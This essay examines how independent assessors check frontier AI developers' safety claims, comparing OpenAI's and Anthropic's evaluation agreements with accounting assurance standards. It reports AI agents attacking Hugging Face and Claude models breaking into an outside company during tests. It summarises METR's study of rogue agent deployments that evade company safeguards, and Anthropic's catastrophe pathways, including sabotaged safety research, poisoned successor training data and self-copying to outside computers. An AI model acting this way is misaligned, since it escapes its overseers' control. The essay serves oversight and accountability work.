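Goodfire, by contrast, will use its tools to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, and that seems right. There is nothing wrong with such work, since it may make OpenAI's models safer. But Goodfire is helping to build the models that a verifier would check, so its involvement shouldn't make outsiders more confident in OpenAI's claims until it publishes something they can examine. Goodfire does at least seem to value its independence. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion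 and Goodfire turned it down.

### What happens when an assessor asks for more

Transluce has published enough of its terms to trace what would happen to a request. Suppose that, two weeks in, its staff notice that all the tests for deception they have seen involve one agent working alone. They ask for records of many agents working together. (The request is invented, but the steps are real.)

OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's request. If it refuses, Transluce can raise the disagreement with its contact at the company, and then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce describes this committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as an independent oversight body. If the disagreement remains unresolved, Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted report.

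Transluce's published terms set no deadline for an answer and don't specify whether the committee can order OpenAI to hand anything over. In a six-week pilot, delay alone could keep Transluce from studying the records. Transluce has used ten of the pilot's 30 working days by the time it asks. If the contact, the executives and the committee each take five working days, the answer arrives on day 25, leaving one week to study the records. Christmas and New Year also fall within the pilot.

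Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. I think this is the most useful term in the four agreements for judging the scope of an assessment.

Each recorded refusal shows readers where the evidence is incomplete, and OpenAI has to weigh that whenever it refuses a request. But the log can only contain what assessors thought to ask for, and they will think of less to ask for if they can't browse internal discussions or talk freely with staff.

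### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

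Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual assessors and the staff they can interview. Transluce says the screening of its team covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are ordinary concerns for any company giving outsiders access to its systems. Approving the interviewees is harder to defend, because it lets OpenAI influence what the assessors learn.

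Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why this was happening, given Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

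According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed the researchers ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi leaves open whether this was justified. Dismissed employees may have a grievance, and they also know how these negotiations went. Even if all three dismissals were justified, OpenAI's remaining staff have watched colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders, and some may now be reluctant to tell an assessor about a danger that nobody has tested.

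OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

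The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall below the standard of employee-like access that Altman set himself. OpenAI also links the agreements to the White House Accord, which is a stronger justification because the Accord calls for much less access.

The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides a better defence of narrow scopes. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgement than human researchers. Six people with four months to answer four questions may well establish more than three people with six days to investigate a whole incident. But Apollo Research had itself argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)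 that meaningful testing requires the access of an employee, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on its model. In November it accepted less access and called the result a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic's first arrangement is broader on paper but much less specific. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They are supposed to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and to identify its blind spots. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers verifying safety commitments. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, which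 includes alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledges that many details are undecided, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Readers therefore can't compare its announcement line by line with Transluce's terms. Accenture's staff might get far more freedom than OpenAI's assessors, or a similar list of approved interviewees.

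The agreements also differ in how assessors are paid. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long run. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. According to Tom's Guide, they have run a joint business group since December 2025. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

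An evaluator with so much revenue at stake might hesitate to insist on wider testing, especially for a danger that would delay a release. But the deal isn't exclusive. Accenture plans to work with other developers and Anthropic with other evaluators, so neither depends wholly on the other. Anthropic is also in talks with METR, which would fund its own work. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

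Unpaid assessments can be narrow. METR's recent one for Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and its summary states that it does not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text. METR can also test public models without an agreement, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done with no company involvement. In these assessments, METR chooses what to test, but it cannot see how the company trained the model or uses it internally.

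### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Before any of the September promises, METR had completed an assessment of a threat rather than of one company's claim. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

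METR organised the evidence by means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months. The exercise covered whole companies and was not tied to a product launch, so it could include internal use.

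METR therefore had more control over the question than it will have at OpenAI. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, though some had that right in earlier arrangements. They did control much of the evidence. They chose what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without METR saying so. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company beyond the four listed took part and then withdrew.

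METR is unusually frank about its restraint. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this influenced the pilot's design and its judgement about which redactions to challenge. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editorial practice, but the dependence METR describes would apply just as much to the scope of an assessment. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to ask about the topic a company least wants to discuss, and requests it never makes wouldn't appear in a log of refused requests.

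## When attestation standards let a practitioner refuse or qualify a narrow scope

Attestation standards forbid practitioners to take on some badly framed engagements, so an accountant who follows one can't always accept a narrow scope to keep a client happy. METR and Apollo are not accountancy firms, so these standards don't bind them. But other competent practitioners can use ISAE 3000 if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. If AI assessors adopted something like it, they would have grounds for refusing a scope that didn't depend on their willingness to displease a developer.

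### What must hold before the work starts

Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's 2013 text of ISAE 3000, a practitioner must check several preconditions before accepting an engagement. The subject matter must be appropriate, meaning that people can identify it and measure it consistently. A model's success rate on a fixed set of hacking exercises qualifies, unlike its general goodness. The criteria must be suitable and available to the intended readers.

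The practitioner must also expect to get the evidence needed. The guidance suggests asking the client to agree in advance to hand over all the relevant information it knows of and to allow unrestricted access to the people the practitioner needs to question. OpenAI's terms with Apollo don't allow unrestricted access, because they limit interviews to staff the company authorises. An accountant offered such terms would not automatically have to decline, but would have to judge whether the authorised staff could supply enough evidence.

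The engagement also needs a rational purpose. To judge this, the practitioner considers what the client wants to exclude and why, whether the report will circulate beyond its intended readers, and whether the client mainly wants to attach the practitioner's name to something. A rational purpose is more likely if the intended readers helped select the criteria, but in AI testing the developer has usually selected them alone.

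If a precondition fails, the practitioner raises it with the client. If the client won't or can't fix it, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement. The same applies if the client's terms restrict the work so much that the practitioner expects to be unable to give any conclusion. The exception is an engagement required by law, but its report cannot refer to ISAE 3000.

The American equivalent is AT-C 105, which covers concepts common to all attestation engagements. Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* names ISAE 3000 as its foundation, so the two overlap heavily. CPA Exam Coach's *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x*, a study card for trainee accountants, lists the American preconditions as a responsible party that takes responsibility, appropriate subject matter, suitable and available criteria, evidence the practitioner expects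 to obtain, a written report and an independent practitioner. The list has no separate test of rational purpose, the test that bears most directly on who chose the scope. The AICPA proposed revisions to AT-C 105 in February 2026 but had not finalised them by August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

### A narrow subject or missing evidence

Accountants use the term "scope limitation" only for a restriction that stops the practitioner from getting evidence. If the invented developer asks for a conclusion on its 8 tested areas and hands over every record about them, leaving out the 12 untested areas does not limit the scope in this sense.

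ISAE 3000 expressly allows a practitioner to report on one aspect of a subject by itself when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to clarify that it doesn't cover the whole subject.

Whether a practitioner can accept a narrow scope depends largely on how the developer words its claim. If the developer writes, "The model scored below our thresholds in these eight areas," the tests match the claim and the practitioner can probably accept. If it writes, "The model is unlikely to cause serious harm," the claim is much broader than the eight tests, and a practitioner who knows about the other twelve areas should find the criteria incomplete.

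A developer whose claim is too broad for its tests can either run more tests or narrow the claim. Narrowing the claim only requires editing a sentence, so a practitioner's power to refuse is much better at preventing exaggerated claims than at getting new tests run.

### The qualities of suitable criteria

ISAE 3000 names five qualities that criteria must have, and the American standard names four.

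| Quality in ISAE 3000 | What it requires | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps readers make decisions | Relevance, defined as relevance to the subject matter |
| Completeness | The information omits no relevant factor that could reasonably be expected to affect decisions readers base on it | Completeness, defined in almost the same way |
| Reliability | Different practitioners would measure the subject reasonably consistently in similar circumstances | Measurability |
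| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | Objectivity |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the information | No separate quality |

A test may not be relevant to the risk it is said to measure. For example, one of the eight tests might be a quiz on general microbiology that the developer presents as a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. Listing the quiz in the report's scope wouldn't fix this, because its name would still mislead readers. The developer could replace the test or describe the result as a microbiology score. If it refuses to do either, the practitioner has good grounds to decline.

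**Reliability.** A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in twenty attempts about 88% of the time. If the criteria only require that the model "fails the hacking exercise", a practitioner who allows one attempt and another who allows twenty will usually reach opposite results. The developer needs to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring rules in writing. The standard also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, such as "our experts were comfortable with the answers". Stating the scope can't make unreliable criteria acceptable, because nobody could say exactly what the test measured.

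Neutrality depends on why the developer chose the eight areas. The list is defensible if the developer picked the eight most worrying areas before seeing any results, but biased if it tested all twenty and kept the eight with good results, even if all eight figures are correct. Telling readers that the report covers eight areas wouldn't help them, because they would assume that nobody had tested the rest. Unless the developer reports the other results, the practitioner should refuse.

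The practitioner may not find out if a developer is hiding twelve bad results. ISAE 3000 requires the client to state in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of, so the developer would have to lie in that statement to keep them hidden. A practitioner could learn more by examining how the developer drew up its list, but that would be a separate engagement.

A result such as "below Tier 2" isn't understandable unless readers are told what Tier 2 means, but this is the easiest failure to fix. Making the criteria available is harder when publishing them might help an attacker, as with some biological threat models. The standard lets a client show the criteria only to the intended users, if the report warns of this, and the practitioner can restrict who receives the report. A government biosecurity office could then use the result, but the public would have little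 basis for judging it.

**Completeness** depends on what readers need for their decisions, so the same eight tests can be complete for one reader but not for another. An insurer whose policy covers only damage from cyberattacks might need just the hacking results. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release needs to know the total risk, which in the earlier example ranged from 0.4% to 5.2% a year depending entirely on the twelve areas that nobody tested. Those areas could reasonably be expected to affect the regulator's decision.

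A clear statement of scope can remedy incompleteness, because the definition of completeness covers only decisions that readers base on the information in question. If the regulator knows that the report covers eight areas, it can look elsewhere for evidence about the others. Often, though, no other evidence is available. For an unreleased model, the developer may be the only party able to run the missing tests, in which case the regulator knows which evidence is missing but still doesn't have it.

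ISAE 3000 gives practitioners a partial basis for refusing a narrow scope. When a client wants a report on part of a larger subject, the guidance suggests considering whether that part is likely to meet readers' needs, and whether the client is leaving out more significant matters with worse outcomes. A practitioner could use this to turn down an engagement even if its narrow scope is clearly labelled. But under the guidance, considering these questions only "may be appropriate", and guidance of this kind adds no requirement of its own. A practitioner who wants the work can therefore consider the missing areas and still accept.

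### Two conclusions on the same tests

The difference that a statement of scope makes is easier to see in writing. Suppose the practitioner has confirmed all eight results with reasonable assurance. The first invented conclusion is silent about the rest:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that Model X is below its danger thresholds is fairly stated, in all material respects, in accordance with the company's evaluation criteria.

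The next one names the exclusions:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that Model X scored below its thresholds in the eight areas listed in Appendix A is fairly stated, in all material respects, in accordance with the company's evaluation criteria. The company chose these areas, and we did not assess whether they are the most important ones. The statement does not cover manipulation, coordination between agents, or the ten other areas in Appendix B, and we express no conclusion on them or on the model's overall safety.

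Both versions of the report rest on the same evidence. A careful reader of the silent version could find eight tests in the evaluation criteria, which the report has to identify, but would not learn that well-informed people could name twelve more. The fuller version is also limited, because Appendix B can contain only dangers that somebody has thought of.

Where the practitioner puts the extra sentences also matters. ISAE 3000 provides for an "Emphasis of Matter" paragraph, which draws attention to something the client has already disclosed, and an "Other Matter" paragraph, which covers something the client has not. If the developer's statement never mentions the twelve areas, the practitioner would have to use an "Other Matter" paragraph. Both kinds of paragraph are separate from the conclusion and must make clear that they don't modify it, so a press release could easily quote the conclusion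 and omit the paragraph. Putting "in the eight areas" in the claim is safer, because anyone quoting the claim would have to remove those words deliberately.

If the developer prints the assurance report inside a longer document, the practitioner must also read the rest of that document and raise any material inconsistency with the developer. A heading such as "Independently verified as safe" should prompt the practitioner to do so. The duty doesn't cover what the chief executive later says in an interview.

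### What readers take a report to mean

Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what an auditor promises the "expectation gap". Surveys over several decades have found that many people expect auditors to catch all fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Those surveys concern how much certainty an audit provides, but readers of an AI safety report may also overestimate how much the verifier examined.

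In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece for Fortune about the White House Accord, Avani Desai imagines an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. She thinks customers might mistake that report for "a broader endorsement of the system", and she wants reports to state what the assessor examined and what it excluded. As chief executive of the assurance firm Schellman, Desai has long experience of how clients use such reports, but she also has a commercial interest because her firm sells AI assurance. She offers no survey or experiment to support her point.

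Under ISAE 3000, practitioners judging what is material may assume that readers have a reasonable knowledge of the subject and are willing to study the information with reasonable diligence. That may be fair for a bank's procurement team, but it is optimistic for someone who sees "independently verified" in a headline about a new chatbot. Summaries could widen the gap between the readers the standard assumes and the actual ones, because exclusions are easy to lose when a report is shortened. An accountant quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* says that most people presenting AI assessments to customers "take a page out of the SOC playbook" and produce something like a SOC 3, a short public version of a longer report.

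Researchers could easily measure the effect by showing one group a conclusion that omits the exclusions and another group one that names them. They would then ask each person which dangers the verifier had checked and how likely the model was to cause serious harm. If the two groups gave similar answers, naming exclusions would be doing more to ease the assessor's conscience than to inform readers, and the case for refusing narrow engagements outright would be stronger.

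### Once the work has begun

Practitioners often discover problems after accepting an engagement. ISAE 3000 then allows several outcomes, depending on whether the problem is with the evidence, the criteria or the claim.

If the developer refuses to hand over the records of its hacking test, the practitioner faces a true scope limitation. If the practitioner judges that the possible effect is material but confined to that test, they issue a qualified conclusion that the developer's statement is fairly stated "except for" the hacking result. If the developer withholds the records for six of the eight tests, the possible effect is probably pervasive, and the practitioner disclaims a conclusion, meaning the report gives none. The practitioner can also withdraw if the law permits.

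Bad criteria can lead to an adverse conclusion rather than a disclaimer. If the practitioner discovers midway that the developer dropped twelve areas because of their results, the reported information is biased, and the bias is probably both material and pervasive. The guidance gives almost exactly this case as an example of when an adverse conclusion is appropriate. In an adverse conclusion, the practitioner states that the information as a whole is wrong or misleading, which is much more damaging than a disclaimer.

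The developer might try to avoid all this by changing the terms, for example by proposing to carry on with only the other seven areas after the practitioner finds a serious error in the hacking result. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must not agree to a change without a reasonable justification, such as a change in what readers need. Even if the change is justified, the practitioner must not disregard evidence obtained before it. The developer also can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence for reasonable assurance is unavailable.

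These rules are strict and would be worth copying into agreements with AI assessors. They make it much harder to narrow the scope after the assessor has learned something unfavorable to the developer. But they don't stop a developer from setting a narrow scope at the start, so a well-advised developer that wanted one would set it then.

Readers may also never learn that a practitioner objected to the scope, because a withdrawal leaves no report and ISAE 3000 doesn't oblige a client to publish a disclaimer or an adverse conclusion. In the public sector, the law sometimes requires the practitioner to tell a minister, the legislature or the public if the client tries to limit the scope. Transluce's published log of declined requests serves a similar purpose, but by agreement rather than by law.

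### How clients keep control of the scope

Even with a scrupulous practitioner, the client has considerable freedom. It can choose which part of a subject is examined and write its own criteria. Criteria are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, but a company-written list may well pass if readers can see it and are plainly warned that it serves a special purpose. Under the guidance, it is "desirable" for the readers or the hiring party to acknowledge that such criteria suit the readers' purposes. The hiring party is usually the developer, so its acknowledgement may be worth little.

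Once the scope is settled, the practitioner also judges how important any errors within it are. ISAE 3000 applies materiality only to the information the engagement covers. If a developer openly asked for a report on eight of twenty areas, leaving out the other twelve can't later count as a material omission, however dangerous those areas turn out to be.

A client that dislikes a refusal can ask someone else. Suppose seven practitioners in ten would turn down a misleading engagement, and the developer approaches five of them, each deciding independently. The chance that at least one accepts is

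1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

Accountants owe their clients confidentiality, so the four who refused would ordinarily keep quiet, and readers would see only the fifth one's report. The numbers in this example are invented, but the incentive is real. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

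SOC 2 is the familiar precedent for letting the client set the scope. Companies that handle other firms' data, such as payroll or cloud-storage providers, commission SOC 2 reports to reassure their customers. CAQ (2022), the American auditors' body, says the reports can cover the security, availability and processing integrity of a company's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in them. In practice, every report covers security, and the client decides which of the other four to add. All sixteen possible combinations are called "SOC 2", so a customer worried about privacy can receive a report that finds no problems but doesn't cover privacy.

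Still, SOC 2 is better than a developer's private list of tests, because the client picks the categories but the AICPA writes the criteria within each one, and a customer who knows there are five categories can see which are missing. AI safety has no agreed list that would make such gaps visible. The AICPA also revises its criteria openly. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reports that the public can comment on the latest draft until 15 January 2027.

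### Criteria written by someone else

When the criteria come from outside, the client does not choose the questions and the practitioner has less work to do. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to readers' needs and come from law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process. This presumption does not cover criteria that a company has developed for sale.

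In October 2026 the AICPA took a step towards outside criteria for AI by partnering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The partners describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

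AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman (2026), the standard's first authorised auditor, explains that AIUC runs thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, repeats tests every quarter and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and reports on it. KPMG (2026) had one of its AI platforms certified in August, in a process that involved more than 900 technical tests. They included attempts to make the system state falsehoods and to hijack it with planted instructions.

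For the invented developer, this would be an improvement in one respect, since it could no longer write all its own questions. But Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which agent to submit, along with the tools and data around it. A developer could certify a customer-service agent and leave out the experimental agents in its research systems. Probably nobody would have submitted the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The questions may therefore be "comprehensive" even though the certificate covers a single product.

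The AICPA's involvement does not settle whether AIUC-1 deserves the presumption of suitability either. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1's status as a standard rests on AIUC's own authority, and AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, earned full accreditation after conducting an audit under AIUC's supervision. A practitioner using AIUC-1 as criteria for a safety claim about a frontier model would still have to ask whether it covered what the claim's readers needed.

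Zeltser worries more that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on every certified agent that caused an insured loss. That is a good answer for insured losses, and having to pay claims also gives AIUC a reason to add tests when those claims reveal a new kind of failure. But the insurance gives it no reason to test for dangers its policies don't cover, because those would cost it nothing.

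## Checking how the developer drew up its list of risks

A practitioner who confirms the hypothetical developer's eight test results has no duty to ask why the developer chose those tests. The developer could also pay the practitioner to examine how it drew up its list of risks and to report on that alongside the results. The developer would still choose the risks, but it would have to explain its choices to the practitioner.

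### What the verifier would inspect

Most of the evidence is paperwork, backed up by interviews with the people who produced it.

| What the verifier asks for | What it checks | What should worry it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources searched, such as research papers, incident databases and the company's own near misses | Whether the search went beyond the categories the company already had | Every source is about biology or hacking |
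| Experts consulted | Who they were, what the company asked and what they answered | Only employees took part, or an expert's warning led to nothing |
| Threats considered and dropped | The long list and every later change to it | There is no long list, or it matches the final one exactly |
| Reasons recorded | Whether the company applied the same rule to every threat | The reasons date from after the test results |

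The dates in the last row could also reveal that a developer tested all twenty areas and kept only the eight with good results, since old versions of the list should include the areas it dropped.

After this work, the verifier could conclude that the developer followed the process it describes, that the process met an outside standard, and that the final list follows from the recorded reasons. The verifier could not conclude that the list is complete, because the records would not include a risk that nobody thought of.

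Even so, the weaker conclusion is worth having. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the developer chose its eight areas carefully, so that the twelve untested ones carry a yearly risk of 0.2%, and that it chose badly, so that they carry 5%. The reader's average estimate is 2.6%. Suppose also that 90% of careful developers would pass a check of their process, but only 30% of careless ones. After a pass, the chance that this developer was careful rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, and the estimate for the untested areas falls to

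0.75 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 5% = 1.4%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how checking the process can give readers some information about areas nobody has tested.

### How the EU does this for sustainability reports

Large companies in the EU already have to let outsiders examine a similar choice. Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, they report on environmental and social matters, but each company decides which topics are material, meaning important enough to report. The test, called "double materiality", counts a topic as material if the company significantly affects people or the environment through it, or if it could significantly affect the company's finances.

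In outline, the company goes through four steps:

1. It maps its business, its suppliers and customers, and the people it affects.
2. It lists the harms, benefits, risks and opportunities it can find, using a list of topics in the reporting standards as a starting point.
3. It scores them. A harm that has already happened gets a score for severity, and a possible harm gets one for likelihood as well. For possible human-rights harms, severity takes precedence over likelihood.
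4. It sets thresholds, decides which topics pass, and describes the whole process in its report.

Under the standards adopted in 2023, a company that decides climate change is not material must explain why in detail. AI developers could usefully copy that rule. OpenAI gave a short explanation when it dropped persuasion, but its own framework did not require a detailed one.

The directive requires an outside provider to give limited assurance on the report, including on the company's process for identifying what to report. In practice the provider interviews the people who ran the process, reads their scoring sheets and compares the outcome with what it knows about the industry. If a chemicals manufacturer left pollution off its list, for example, the provider would probably ask why.

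In many of the first assurance reports, published in 2025, the provider said it had sought to understand the company's process for identifying risks but gave no conclusion on how effective it was. It had checked only that the company followed the process it described and that the result met the reporting standards. French auditors give a separate conclusion on the process, but only with limited assurance.

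EFRAG, the body that drafts the reporting standards, reviewed 656 of the first reports. Nearly all the companies treated climate change and their own workforce as material, but only a small minority treated every topic as material. So companies do use their freedom to leave topics out, as the rules intend. Assurance providers rarely issued qualified opinions. This may be because they persuaded companies to fix their lists before publication, or because limited assurance seldom turns up a missing topic, but readers can't tell which from the published opinions.

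In November 2024 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which wrote ISAE 3000, published ISSA 5000, a dedicated standard for assurance of sustainability reports. It takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It requires the practitioner to understand how the company decides what to report. It also separates two meanings of materiality, the company's choice of topics and the practitioner's judgement about how big an error has to be before it matters. AI assessors would need the same distinction. The requirement for a separate opinion on the company's process comes from EU law, not from ISSA 5000.

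In February 2026, the EU limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which excludes most of the companies originally in scope. It also dropped its plan to eventually move from limited to reasonable assurance, and postponed its own standards for limited assurance until 2027. The remaining companies still need assurance that covers how they chose what to report. But EFRAG's simplified draft of the reporting standards, from December 2025, lets a company start from its business model and settle the obvious topics quickly, without scoring every item. This saves a lot of work but leaves a verifier fewer records to read.

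The precedent applies only partly to AI. A sustainability assurance provider can compare a company's list with a common list of topics and with competitors' reports. There are few frontier AI developers, and their lists differ, so comparison with competitors is a weaker check.

### Risk identification in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has gone some way towards a common list for AI. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies to the makers of the most capable models, and it has four risks that every signatory must consider:

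- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The fourth probably helps explain why OpenAI, a signatory, included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* a year after removing persuasion from its other list.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four. They list risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using general sources, such as research literature, incident records and interviews with experts, and what they know about the model and similar ones. They also consider relevant information from the AI Office (the European Commission's body for AI) and its scientific panel. Signatories then analyse the possible risks, decide which are "systemic" (roughly, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), and write scenarios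 for each of those. They report the process and its results to the AI Office.

The Code sets a stricter minimum than the sustainability rules, since no signatory can decide that cyberattacks are immaterial, but its checks are weaker. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator can be found. But those evaluators test the model for risks the developer has already identified. Unlike the sustainability directive, the chapter doesn't require a signatory to hire anyone to check the identification itself. That job falls to the AI Office, which has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026. A signatory could therefore do a superficial search for risks beyond the four, find none, and have excellent evaluators confirm its results on the four.

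### How companies score on finding risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives some evidence of how seriously companies had committed to such a search. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria for risk identification cover how a company classifies known risks, whether it searches for unknown ones, and how it models the way a risk could lead to harm.

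The median score for risk identification among the twelve companies was 16%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would still have reached only 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as weapons and hacking and include no process for identifying other risks.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what the companies do. The scores involve judgement, and they reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural, since they are comparing a young field with industries that have decades of practice. The ratings also predate the 2026 versions of several frameworks.

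They still matter for this remedy because a verifier can only check a process that exists. If a developer has no procedure for spotting new threats, the verifier has little to attest to, and its most useful finding would be that the procedure is missing. The developer's internal auditors seem unlikely to report this first, since seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit.

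### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic has gone further than most in writing down why it thinks its list is good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals with three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the first of these sections, Anthropic sets out eight pathways to catastrophe. They include a model that deliberately does poor safety research, one that poisons the training data of its successors, one that copies itself to outside computers, and one that undermines decisions in a major government. Anthropic then divides the total expected harm into three parts:

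total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately.

The second part corresponds to the invented developer's twelve untested areas. Under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that this part is small. Its argument is largely that the company thought hard about the question and that these are the serious possibilities it found. That is weak support, but because Anthropic states the claim, a reviewer can at least dispute it.

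METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its plans for independent evaluators, so the reviewers didn't have the access described in those plans. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. thezvi summarized the outcome in a heading as METR questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

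Reviewers in this position can look for omissions by comparing the eight pathways with threats they know from their own work and by checking the reasoning for gaps. One possible omission is an agent that breaks into an outside company during a test. Claude models did this four times, yet none of the eight pathways plainly describes it. Anthropic might correctly answer that these break-ins were nowhere near catastrophic, but a reviewer could still ask whether a worse one would fit any of the pathways.

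The three threats listed in the Risk Report's table of contents do not include criminals using Claude to hack. Anthropic takes that danger seriously. In a reply reprinted by thezvi, its chief executive says the company held back its Mythos-class models from February to June until it had stronger safeguards against such hacking. But a verifier whose contract covered only the Risk Report would not examine those safeguards.

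Reviewers who see only documents can't find out whether an employee proposed a ninth pathway and a manager removed it, and neither can other readers of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's reviewers had the internal version, so they could read what was redacted from the public one, but they had to presume much the same about anything Anthropic had never put into the report.

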